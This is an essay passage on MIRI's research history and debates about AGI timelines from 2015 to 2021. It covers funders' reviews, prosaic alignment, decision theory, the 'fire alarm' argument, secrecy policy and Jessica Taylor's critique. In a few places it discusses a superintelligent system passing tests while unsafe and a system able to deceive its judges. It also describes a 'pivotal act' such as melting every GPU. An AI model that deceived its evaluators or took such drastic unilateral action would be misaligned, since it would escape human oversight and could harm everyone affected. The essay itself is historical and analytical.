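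Most of the advisers also did not think that solving the problems MIRI had chosen would be crucial for reducing the risk. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the use of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within twenty years. By "transformative", Open Philanthropy meant AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. That twenty-year period still has ten years to run, but deep learning is now the basis of every leading system, and Kokotajlo's forecasts fall well inside the period.

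MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they discussed the work for much longer than they had time to. If MIRI was right, their low opinion of the results is weak evidence of how much progress it had made. But donors would then also have no practical way to tell good work in this field from bad.

The choice of judges is another reason for caution. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued against MIRI's approach in 2013, and the advisers had an intuition that safety research works best when it stays close to the latest machine learning. But outside academics also found most of the papers unimpressive. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy called its judgement of the agenda's value particularly tentative.

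Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year instead. It wanted to support an unusual approach that might prove more valuable than it looked, and to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem. It also thought MIRI might attract more people to the field. However, it believed MIRI's public manner had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem. The grant, which MIRI (2016) announced on 6 September, was still the largest the institute had ever received.

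The logical induction paper came out the same month, too late for the outside reviewers to consider. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. By then, a respected machine-learning researcher had given Open Philanthropy a very favourable review of logical induction. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy had also worried in 2016 that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended, because it had made few other grants in the field. The increase shows that one good result could change a funder's mind about MIRI's chances, but it does not resolve the advisers' doubt about whether the theory would be ready in time.

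Problems in the 2014 agenda were supposed to matter on any timeline, but by October 2016 at least two of MIRI's researchers were also explicitly taking dates into account. At that month's session, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, said he would probably do something different if steering universities and companies towards safety looked too difficult, MIRI's research was too slow, and his own estimate of the time left was short enough. Jessica Taylor, who was leading a new programme on machine learning, said one of her reasons for this work was that early dates deserve more attention, because less safety research will exist if AGI comes soon.

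### Christiano's alternative: prosaic alignment

Christiano had worked with MIRI on the mathematics, but in November 2016 he published an essay arguing for a different priority. He thought people might build AGI by scaling up existing machine learning, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called such a system "prosaic AGI" and called the research that assumes it "prosaic alignment".

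He argued that researchers should study this case first because they already knew roughly what the system would look like. They could write down a training method, look for ways it would produce a dangerous system, and try to improve it. If they failed, they would at least have a clearer reason to ask AI developers to hold back. They also could not count on learning what they needed as AGI approached, since by assumption its makers would gain no major insight along the way.

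One of his own proposals starts with a model that imitates a person answering questions. The person then answers harder questions with the help of many copies of the model, and a new model learns to imitate the whole group. Each repetition should produce a more capable system, while the person still directs how the copies work together.

Christiano's approach suits short timelines better than MIRI's. AGI that requires no new ideas could arrive as soon as somebody pays for enough computing power, and engineers can test at least parts of his proposals on existing systems. His approach is still partly theoretical, because nobody can yet test how a method behaves when the system is far more capable than its teachers.

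Replying for MIRI in October 2016, Soares said that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be to align a system without a correct, principled theory of how it reasons abstractly. Both saw this as a central reason for their different priorities. Soares's position rested on MIRI's older argument that a superintelligent system could pass its tests and still be unsafe. Yudkowsky later criticised Christiano's scheme more directly. He doubted that small errors in imitation would stay small when many copies worked together, and argued that a system assembled from safe parts might not itself be safe.

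Christiano was right to take the machine-learning route seriously, since companies have made much more progress by scaling up neural networks than anyone has by following a theory of ideal agents. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs using people's judgements about which of two short clips showed better behaviour, and companies later trained chatbots in a similar way. Soares's objection concerned systems much more intelligent than the people judging them, so the success of chatbots does not refute it.

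### Later work on the same problems

Researchers have kept working on both the Löbian obstacle and logical induction. The original logical induction algorithm could not choose between actions, and in 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer adapted the ideas behind it to agents that must do so. Demski had joined MIRI in 2016 and continued this research after MIRI ended its agent foundations team.

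*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returned to tiling agents. It relied on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. Its agents use Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. If the coin lands heads, an agent that considers only its present situation keeps its $10, but an updateless agent pays, because agreeing to pay before the toss is worth $45 on average.

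Demski and colleagues first considered an agent that chooses its entire plan at once, with a response to every situation. They assumed that rewards depend only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, there is then an equally good plan that produces the same behaviour without rewriting, so the agent never has a positive reason to rewrite itself. They found this proof unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in a single calculation. It therefore avoids the difficulty that Löb's theorem had exposed, which was how to trust a later self whose reasoning it cannot foresee.

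A more realistic agent decides each action when the time comes, but it may then fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too and earn $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself. To prove that the agent would keep its design, Demski and colleagues had to assume that it never meets problems of this kind, an assumption they called "bold and unjustifiable". They then tried narrower assumptions that would require the agent to reason about its own decisions. They presented all their results as preliminary sketches and wrote that such theorems were still far from offering significant practical advice.

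## 2015 to 2020: earlier dates and a turn to engineering in private

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Go has far more possible moves per turn than chess, so a program cannot win just by looking many moves ahead. Some forecasters had recently predicted that such a victory was at least ten years away. A year later, MIRI told its supporters that its senior staff now thought early AGI was more likely than they had before.

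### What moved the dates

Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 by searching very fast and judging positions with rules its makers had written for chess. AlphaGo instead learned most of its judgement. DeepMind trained one neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, improved it through self-play, and trained a second network to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo then used both networks to search through possible moves.

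Yudkowsky read the paper on AlphaGo's design and concluded that existing techniques would go further towards general ability than he had expected. He also lowered his opinion of the human brain, because he would have expected its general learning ability to be hard to match at Go, and DeepMind had matched it with gradient descent and a great deal of hardware. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. He did not think the same method would scale to AGI.

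In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI drew a similar lesson. In a few months, AlphaGo had gone from being unable to beat the weakest professionals in standard play to dominating the best, without any new conceptual breakthrough. MIRI therefore reduced its estimate of how many breakthroughs AGI still needed. It also listed three other developments: AI had become more exciting and better funded, which would attract more talented people; DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory were openly trying to build AGI; and research groups associated with AGI looked more profitable. These three are reasons to expect AGI sooner only if extra people and money bring it closer, so they fit poorly with Yudkowsky's older belief that AGI depended mainly on a few insights.

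MIRI reported that its research staff on average gave "moderately higher probability to AGI's being developed before 2035" than they had a year or two earlier. It added that they had reached no consensus, and that their combined estimate was still a "medium-to-high probability" that there would be no AGI by a date such as 2035. If "medium-to-high" meant 60%, the staff gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving within eighteen years, perhaps up from 30%.

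MIRI gave no figure for the combined estimate and never published the individual ones, so outsiders cannot tell whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved a lot. Nor will they be able to score anyone's forecast in 2035. The estimates probably varied widely. In a 2013 draft, Yudkowsky had put his own median at about 2035 and his colleague Carl Shulman's at about 2080. The average may have risen mostly because other people moved closer to Yudkowsky.

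MIRI immediately connected the new dates to its plans. If AGI came soon, few new organisations would have time to become important, so good relations with DeepMind and OpenAI mattered more. Shorter timelines also changed which research would produce useful results in time, and made it more likely that AGI would resemble the machine learning of the day. MIRI wrote that it had already been changing its plans in both areas for various reasons, and was now doing so more quickly and confidently.

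### Why no event would settle the date

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), Yudkowsky argued that nothing short of AGI itself would make everyone agree that AGI was near. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke.

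Yudkowsky thought the others had hesitated because they were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can all leave without embarrassment.

He gave several reasons why AGI would have no such alarm. One was that a technology can look distant even to its inventors until shortly before it works, and people outside the leading project know even less. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

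Researchers also tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard the work feels with their current tools. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. The first impressive tasks that machines master will be those that turn out easier than people thought, so sceptics can dispute every milestone by saying the task was easy, as they did with some justification about chess.

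At one conference, a panel of prominent AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One named a robot that could put away clean dishes without breaking them, and the other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky inferred that the panel's confidence in long timelines did not come from a worked-out model of progress.

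His historical examples are selective, since he chose inventions that came sooner than their inventors expected. He accepted that people had also said "fifty years" when the wait really was decades. The examples support the point that not knowing how to build something is poor evidence of how long it will take. They do not show that AGI is near, and he did not claim that they do.

One reader illustrated this with a twenty-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up always expects to need another twenty rolls, even just before the 1 appears. This is a good model if AGI depends on an unpredictable insight, but if AGI comes from steady progress, forecasters should be able to see the wait getting shorter.

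Yudkowsky's case for starting work did not depend on a short timeline. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had said that if aliens were due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing today. Yudkowsky advised anyone who planned to work on alignment "later" to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could, and to publish it despite its faults.

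In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the predicted date for automating all occupations was nearly eighty years later than the one for automating all tasks. Yudkowsky took this partly as a sign that people were giving socially acceptable answers. One reader disputed this, pointing out that the researchers asked about occupations had first given dates for a series of increasingly difficult jobs. They may have made each date later than the last to be consistent. Another reader noted that people react to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, and suggested that researchers could likewise train themselves to respond to a milestone chosen in advance.

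Grace (2021) wrote the most developed reply, *Beyond fire alarms*. She argued that alarms also give cautious people an excuse to leave and an authority to cite, and that most of these effects can come gradually. A worried person could already cite surveys in which AI researchers gave about a 5% chance of extinction. People had taken precautions over climate change, the ozone hole and genetic engineering without any one moment when worrying became acceptable. She also suggested that people could deliberately build fire alarms for AI.

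Yudkowsky could still be right that experts will not agree on a date, but Grace's reply weakens his conclusion that society will go on failing to respond. MIRI's later experience supports her. After the release of ChatGPT, MIRI found the public and policymakers more receptive to its warnings than it had expected. The date is still unsettled, and Ord's forecast of 2026 was still very broad.

### A plan worked out backwards from its goal

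In its December 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) explained how it thought humanity could survive the arrival of AGI. It started from a good outcome, asked for the likeliest way to reach it, and repeated the question until it arrived at something people could do now. In outline, the plan was:

1. Humanity eventually works out what a good long-run future would be and brings it about.
2. To do so without rushing, it needs a stable period in which to gain knowledge and better judgement.
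3. Before that, somebody has to end the "acute risk period", during which AGI could cause a catastrophe.
4. This takes a powerful new technology, and the likeliest way to get one soon enough is to have AGI systems carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks.
5. Those systems should be aligned and have only the abilities that the job requires.
6. The project that builds them needs a technological lead and a detailed understanding of how they solve problems.
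7. Leading researchers therefore have to steer early towards designs that people can understand and align.

MIRI meant its own research to help with the last step. It expected that aligning most other designs afterwards would delay a project by several years, which would be too long if the project had close rivals.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues call step three a pivotal act. He later gave the example of building self-replicating microscopic machines and using them only to melt every graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train AI. He did not intend to do this, and thought other acts would need less alignment work, but he used it to show how drastic an act would have to be. He expected that, at best, only a few groups would have AGI for a period of three months to two years, and that somebody would have to act within that time.

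The system in step five is a "minimal aligned AGI". "Minimal" refers to its abilities, and MIRI added a note asking people not to read the phrase as "minimally aligned". MIRI expected alignment to be very difficult and thought each extra ability would make it harder.

The project would also have to be "operationally adequate", with strong security, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, sufficient resources, the ability to keep its research closed, and a high priority on alignment work. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all these conditions. It thought anything from a small start-up to a large multinational collaboration might develop AGI, so the plan did not require MIRI to build the system itself. This was closer to Muehlhauser's modest view of MIRI's role than to Yudkowsky's "just go do it".

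The goal was also much more limited than in 2004, when Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out humanity's extrapolated volition and act on it, which would have shaped the whole future. Under the 2017 plan, the first AGI would do a limited job, and people would decide about the long-term future later. One of Yudkowsky's examples is to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without causing a disaster. This would take extraordinary technical ability but comparatively little knowledge of what people value.

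In 2022 an alignment researcher questioned whether the smaller target was easier. The researcher argued that the general idea of an agent's goals might have a fairly short mathematical definition, while "without undesirable side effects" involves a lot of hidden complexity. Yudkowsky replied that extrapolated volition would be unnecessary if people had such tidy mathematical goals and researchers knew what they were. In practice, he said, developers would have to infer what people want from data gathered while the system was weak, then rely on the result once the system could deceive or kill the people judging it.

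Another critic doubted that a few people could hold so much power for years without making a terrible mistake, and wanted researchers to finish the theory of extrapolated volition before AGI arrived and share it widely. MIRI's Rob Bensinger answered that an AI acting on extrapolated volition would take just as much control of the world, and that its makers would have had less time to check its direction. He could imagine supporting the plan if he were confident that AGI was more than 200 years away, but he put most of his probability on dates such as eight or 25 years away.

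Bensinger saw a short timeline as a reason to aim for a more limited theory. The critic's worry about power remains serious, because the stable period works only if whoever ends the acute risk period can be trusted afterwards. Bensinger accepted that the plan carried this risk, but thought the alternative was extinction.

### Programming in search of a theory

The research that MIRI began in 2017 relied much more on programming. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) gave the fullest public description of it but withheld the technical details. The work grew out of separate ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. One aim was to find entirely new foundations for optimisation (the search for good solutions) that would be as widely useful as gradient descent but easier to understand and align. Another was to identify parts of thinking that people could inspect and recognise as thinking. The team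 also wanted to experiment with deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet turned into working programs.

The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language in which programs look like mathematical functions, and often analysed it with type theory. A type specifies what kind of thing a piece of code accepts and returns. If a function accepts a list of numbers, for example, a program that gives the function somebody's name instead will not run. In more powerful type systems, a type can express a theorem, and any program of that type is a proof of it. Soares told prospective engineers that they could see clearly how they were doing, because their code would either pass or fail the type check, and they would either have a proof or not.

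Soares described the purpose as "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity. If eight plus infinity is still infinity, subtracting infinity from both sides seems to prove that eight is zero. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about this, but students can now avoid the mistake by learning concepts developed since then. MIRI wanted similarly clear concepts for "optimisation" and for "aiming" a powerful AI at a task. The software was a way to test ideas quickly, and Soares did not expect it to compete with ordinary machine learning. He said that anyone who was not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by this work.

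MIRI also thought programming would let it grow. Previously, it had known how to speed up its research only by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician, but now it could use good engineers from many backgrounds, even without a doctorate or research experience. In late 2017 it set out to hire about ten researchers in two years, mostly software engineers. Its research staff had grown by two by its 2018 fundraiser and by eight by the end of 2019. Its spending rose from about $1.9 million in 2017 to more than $7.4 million in 2020, though the 2020 figure includes the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. Soares still thought stating the alignment problem precisely was "likely to be a serial challenge", which limited how much extra engineers could help.

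MIRI's engineering work therefore increased as its expected dates for AGI moved earlier. If short timelines had been the reason for its devotion to theory, we would expect the opposite. MIRI's own statements partly support a link between shorter timelines and more engineering. In 2017 it said that shorter timelines had changed its research priorities. In 2018 Soares wrote that "haste is essential", that many of his colleagues were somewhat alarmed by the speed of machine learning, and that MIRI was therefore eager to find the right people quickly.

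The claim that the new dates caused the programme is only an inference, and some evidence points the other way. According to Soares, Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the work in 2015, before most of the events that changed MIRI's estimate. At least one of the new directions drew heavily on ideas that he had considered that year. MIRI had also said in 2015 that it might run several research programmes once it could support a larger team, and large donations in 2017 made this possible. The new dates probably led MIRI to expand work that it already found promising.

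MIRI had said that shorter timelines made AGI more likely to resemble present machine learning, which Christiano recommended studying. Its leaders instead looked for an alternative to gradient descent. Soares argued that an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to align, even if those systems became much more reliable. Shorter timelines had changed how fast MIRI wanted to work more than its view of what a solution would look like.

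### Research kept private by default

In April 2017 MIRI said it would keep its exploratory research private at least until late that year. In November 2018 Soares announced a broader rule, "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety.

One reason was that Soares believed MIRI would reach the important insights sooner if its researchers did not have to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders. He compared their work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electromagnetism but could not put it into mathematics. Most scientists could safely ignore the notebooks until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

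Another reason was that the work might help somebody build an unsafe AGI. Soares gave two examples of how a mathematical idea can affect technology. In interval arithmetic, a computer tracks an upper and a lower limit for each number, so users know how large the error could be. This makes calculations more reliable but not faster, and ideas of this kind are safe to publish. Probability theory does not by itself enable a computer to recognise a cat, but it was central to discovering the machine learning that does. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of idea MIRI would find.

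Privacy also seemed to help people think. Some researchers had been avoiding ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered, and reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew nothing would be shared.

Short timelines were a reason to spend less time on explanation. But helping AI developers was also less dangerous if AGI was very near, because they would have no time to build on MIRI's ideas. Soares acknowledged this, and added that there was "significant uncertainty and disagreement about timelines inside MIRI". He did not want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short, so part of the case for secrecy depended on the possibility that AGI was far off.

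Soares expected the rule to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism, and outside researchers would be unable to build on its results. He said that these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the rule years earlier, when it depended more on outreach and had less money. The rule also removed the sort of outside review that had helped MIRI win a larger grant in 2017.

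### The admission of December 2020

At the end of 2019 MIRI was disappointed with the concrete results of the new research but still felt it was making "steady progress". A year later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put it more mildly, telling supporters that there had been less concrete progress than expected and that MIRI was scaling the work back.

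The expected date of AGI was part of the stated reason. Soares wrote that they had been "moving too slowly, given our sense of how far off AGI may be" and how difficult alignment seemed. Because the field was working to a deadline, he thought it better to abandon slow work and look for something with a real chance of affecting the first AGI systems. He gave no date, so it is unclear whether the leaders' timelines had shortened since 2017 or their estimate of the remaining work had grown.

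Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others began new experiments. Meanwhile, MIRI continued its mathematical work. Garrabrant published "Cartesian frames", a way of describing agents that does not take the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as given. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration. The failure did not lead MIRI to adopt mainstream alignment research, since its leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives.

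Because the privacy rule kept the code and results private, outside researchers cannot tell which of Soares's three explanations for the failure is correct, or whether a similar project would be worth trying.

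## 2017 to 2022: careers, secrecy and the charge that short timelines were self-serving

While MIRI was changing its research, some members of the community were asking what an earlier date for AGI meant for their own jobs and savings. Early in 2018, a LessWrong writer who goes by Raemon published *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, which combined his own views with advice from Andrew Critch. Critch had worked with MIRI, founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and helped run the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley. Raemon paraphrased the advice from conversations, so the wording is his own.

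### Quit your job and study AI

Raemon had asked Critch what he would tell people who wanted to donate to AI safety. Critch answered that anyone with enough savings to live comfortably for three years should quit their job, study AI full time, work out what to do and then do it. He expected the studying to take between six months and two years, and the remaining savings were meant to keep people from having to think about running out of money. He intended the advice only for people who could already direct their own work and had no comparably important plans.

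His main reason was a shortage of people. He knew very few who understood both the technical work and the politics between organisations, so he could not delegate a complicated task and trust that it would get done. Donors could pay people to retrain, but would struggle to tell who deserved the money. Someone who retrained using their own savings would benefit anyway, because they would understand the coming changes.

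Critch's timeline mattered most to his advice on spending. He thought there might be only ten years left, so he favoured almost any purchase that saved time, such as taxis, meal deliveries and a personal assistant. Raemon, who was more cautious about pace, thought that ten or twenty years was still a marathon and that people who sprinted for six months would collapse.

The same reasoning applies to saving for retirement. Suppose that a thirty-year-old plans to retire at 65, and that savings will be useless if AGI comes first. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year until it comes, a median of sixty years gives a 67% chance that the savings will matter, and a median of twenty years gives a 30% chance. The shorter timeline makes saving worth less than half as much, but a 30% chance of being old without a pension is still a good reason to save something. Savings could even become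 more valuable if AGI takes people's jobs but doesn't reduce the value of their investments. For a couple deciding whether to have children, the date matters less than what they expect to happen afterwards, because an early AGI that goes well is no reason to hesitate.

In 2016 Raemon thought AGI might be 25 to 100 years away. By 2018 he considered ten years plausible, twenty quite possible and thirty quite likely. He admitted that he had based the new numbers to an embarrassing degree on what clever people he respected seemed to think. He also saw a decent chance that those people were in an information cascade, in which everyone adjusts their views to match everyone else's.

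A cascade can cause large errors. Suppose one argument should double the odds of an early date, and someone who starts at 50% hears it from five friends who all got it from the same source. That person should move to 67%, but will move to 97% if they treat each friend as independent evidence.

One reader asked what had happened since early 2016 to justify a shorter timeline. The reader thought results were coming faster, but mostly within the limits of deep learning as people already understood it, which would also fit a temporary boom. Raemon replied that he should probably weaken his claim or justify it better. He had been impressed by three DeepMind systems: one that learned Atari games from screen pixels, AlphaGo, and the simpler and stronger AlphaGo Zero.

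### People who changed course and people who did not

Several people described their own choices in the discussion of Raemon's post and elsewhere. They all chose to write on forums about AI risk, so they are not a representative sample of the community.

A software developer in the American Bible Belt spent the first weeks of 2018 working out how to catch up on AI. The developer knew nobody nearby who took the subject seriously and was afraid of losing years to the recommended reading. Matthew Graves, who handled much of MIRI's recruiting, replied that MIRI was hiring engineers and that they did not need to know much about alignment. He advised finding an interesting open problem first and then learning the tools it required.

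Another engineer left Triplebyte, a recruitment company for programmers, to study machine learning. He wrote that he left because there were enough other good things he could be doing with his time. He also interviewed candidates for MIRI as a volunteer. MIRI then offered him a full-time job, and Paul Christiano offered him a one-month trial at OpenAI. He took the trial, mostly to learn how people there thought about AI safety.

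A physicist with a doctorate in loop quantum gravity had studied AI safety online for about a year and hoped to work on it full time. She was helping to organise a research camp where beginners would spend several months on a project, including two weeks together in Gran Canaria, and finish with the first draft of a paper. A camp like this suits a short timeline much better than a doctorate does, but the organisers said they were running it because too few experts were available to train newcomers.

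Any of these people might have moved towards AI safety even if they had expected AGI later. Jessica Taylor, the MIRI researcher who had said in 2016 that early dates deserved extra attention, had made a similar choice in 2015. After a master's degree at Stanford, she had job offers from Google and MIRI and chose MIRI, which paid less. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she recalls doing so because of the importance of alignment and the quality of her colleagues. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality.) She had already decided against a doctorate because she thought industry offered a better chance to work on important problems.

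Other people turned down work because it was unrelated to AI. One member of the community recalled suggesting to a few unemployed computer scientists that they start a company together. One, who thought everything else was irrelevant, would consider it only if the company worked on alignment.

Some people defended long projects. One LessWrong reader complained in 2019 that people often answered long-term proposals with "but timelines are short", meaning that AGI would make further work pointless within five to 25 years. The reader accepted that they might be right, but noticed that most of them weren't making ten-year plans. This reader was practising planning five or more years ahead, and thought that nobody working on AI risk should put all their probability on AGI arriving in the next fifteen years. Another reader had neither a ten-year nor a fifty-year plan, and said this was because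 making one was hard and that AI had little to do with it.

The complaint has some merit. Someone who sincerely expects AGI in fifteen years still has time for a ten-year project, so a short timeline is a poor reason to plan only a month ahead.

### Taylor's charge

Taylor left MIRI in 2017, and in 2019 she published an essay on LessWrong that called short timelines a scam. It began with an unnamed AI organisation that expected AGI within twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret because they might help somebody build it sooner. A colleague had called this a very good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

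Taylor described two incentives to predict early dates. One was funding, since a project is worth more if it is likely to succeed soon. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that researchers would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union put €1.3 billion into his Human Brain Project, which she said many people already considered a failure by 2013.

The other incentive was fear of a rival. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and the Defense Department started a large programme of its own. The Japanese project missed many of its goals. Taylor quoted a 1992 newspaper report that some American scientists said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to get more government money. Taylor heard something similar in conversations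 about AI risk, where people said that others would soon build an unsafe AGI, so "we" had to build one first and discuss the strategy in private.

Taylor also thought AI researchers punished their critics. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that existing techniques were not enough for AGI, his colleagues in AI at MIT did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. In 2018 researchers told Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of deep learning, to offer his own solution or make his case at scientific conferences. She argued that if every critic has to propose another way to build AGI, the public will hear only competing stories about how AGI might come soon.

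Her claim was narrower than the word "scam" suggests. She thought most of the people involved were deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying. She did not claim to be certain that AGI was more than twenty years away, and she accepted that less general AI might change the world before then. But she said people were "being duped into believing a lie", and cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

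### The replies

An incentive to make a claim does not make the claim false. Suppose an honest forecaster would announce an early date 80% of the time if AGI were near and 20% of the time if it were not. A listener who had thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was near should raise that to 50% after hearing the announcement. If a forecaster with money at stake would announce an early date 90% of the time if AGI were near and 60% of the time if it were not, the listener should raise it only to 27%. The incentive makes the announcement much weaker evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to go below 20%.

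One critic thought an equally persuasive essay could "prove" a bias towards late dates, or towards either American political party. Many people who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits rather than businesses, and many of those Taylor criticised were professors. Another reader pointed out that nonprofits and academics also have reason to exaggerate, because people seek their advice when a technology looks dangerous.

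Other readers thought that AI researchers leaned towards long timelines instead. Prominent figures such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had said publicly that AGI was far off. Researchers who remembered earlier collapses in funding had reason to fear another if the public expected too much. Taylor accepted that there was pressure towards conventional opinions, which at the time meant medium or long timelines, and that it belonged in the same analysis. But she never estimated which pressure was stronger, so her essay could not show that the typical published date was too early.

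The evidence about Marcus was also weaker than it looked. Zachary Lipton, one of the researchers Taylor had quoted against him, replied that she had taken his words slightly out of context. Lipton was more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was. Taylor added a note to the essay. Another reader contrasted Marcus with Dreyfus, whose critics had thought AGI was close. Marcus's critics, in this reader's view, were annoyed because they thought hardly anyone serious believed that, and that he was claiming credit for a common opinion. Taylor answered that some people plainly did believe AGI was close.

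Most of the discussion was about motives, but one reader disputed Taylor's numbers. Her preliminary forecast had compared training a human-level AI with training AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. She was 99% sure that the AI would need more than 10,000 times as many simulated lifetimes as AlphaZero had needed games. The reader put the chance at about 50%, with a 5–10% chance that the AI would need many fewer lifetimes than AlphaZero's games. Taylor answered that acting sensibly in the world over a month is much harder to learn than a game of Go.

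This disagreement matters more than the one about incentives, because if training had to require as many resources as Taylor thought, AGI would be far away even if every forecaster were honest. Companies have since avoided some of that requirement by training networks on huge amounts of human writing, so the networks do not have to discover everything by trial and error.

Nobody can yet say whether the forecasts she doubted were wrong, because twenty years from her essay is 2039 and the executives' ten years run to 2029. But her technical doubts have held up poorly. She relied largely on Marcus, who wrote in 2012 that deep learning had no obvious way to perform logical inferences. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both built on deep learning, reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One participant in the original discussion wrote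 six years later that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects, and that the "boosters" had been right about the direction whatever their incentives.

The charge fits MIRI only in part. Its income grew after it told donors in 2017 that early AGI had become more likely. But an organisation mainly after money would probably have publicised a more dramatic forecast than MIRI's hedged one, and would hardly have adopted a privacy rule its own director expected to hurt fundraising. The charge is stronger when applied to MIRI's secrecy, because outsiders could not check any reasons it withheld.

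### Whether a date can be dangerous

Taylor wrote in her essay that a well-regarded person in the field had discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments, on the grounds that people who thought them through might bring AGI closer. In 2021 she added that someone had given her the same reason for not publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive.

Few people defended the strongest form of this reasoning, but some thought it contained a real concern. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, compared explaining a short timeline to publicly discussing whether nuclear weapons were possible, which would have done harm even before anyone had built one. If combining two known techniques would make AGI easier to build, someone who describes the combination to explain their short timeline is also telling others how to do it. In about 2014, this employee had noticed that software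 for altering images might also work on music, because a recording can be turned into a kind of picture. The first paper the employee knew of on something similar appeared in 2018. A public post might have led to that paper sooner, or might have had no effect.

Another reader believed that discussion of short timelines had influenced research on scaling laws, which describe how a network improves with more computing power and data. The reader thought this had encouraged OpenAI to build larger models and had sped up progress by a decent amount, but still considered public discussion worthwhile.

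Most of the danger in publishing a timeline comes from explaining the reasons for it. An engineer can't learn how to build AGI from the statement "AGI will probably come by 2035". One participant therefore proposed that people publish their full probability distribution and say how much of it rests on private reasons and how much on general considerations, such as how often past forecasts came true. Outsiders could then at least discount the private part. A sceptic could also look for an intermediary both sides trusted to hear the private reasons.

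The MIRI employee thought that even a strategy could reveal technical facts, and gave the Space Shuttle as an example. The American government's claim that the Shuttle would save money was implausible. In the employee's telling, Soviet planners concluded that it must have a secret use and built a copy to be ready. The story also shows how secrecy can mislead, because the planners wrongly assumed that the Americans had a good reason. People who adopted an early date for AGI because MIRI seemed to know something risked making the same mistake.

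### What Taylor recalled of MIRI

Taylor's memoir appeared in October 2021, about four years after the events it describes. It gives her view of how shorter AGI timelines affected the people who worked at MIRI.

She remembered another attendee at an AI conference in Asilomar, California, in early 2017 joking about a "short timelines bug" going around. An unnamed prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AGI would come in five to fifteen years. She wrote that the leaders of MIRI and CFAR were part of the trend. One person had noticed that his timeline only ever got shorter, and decided to make the whole change at once.

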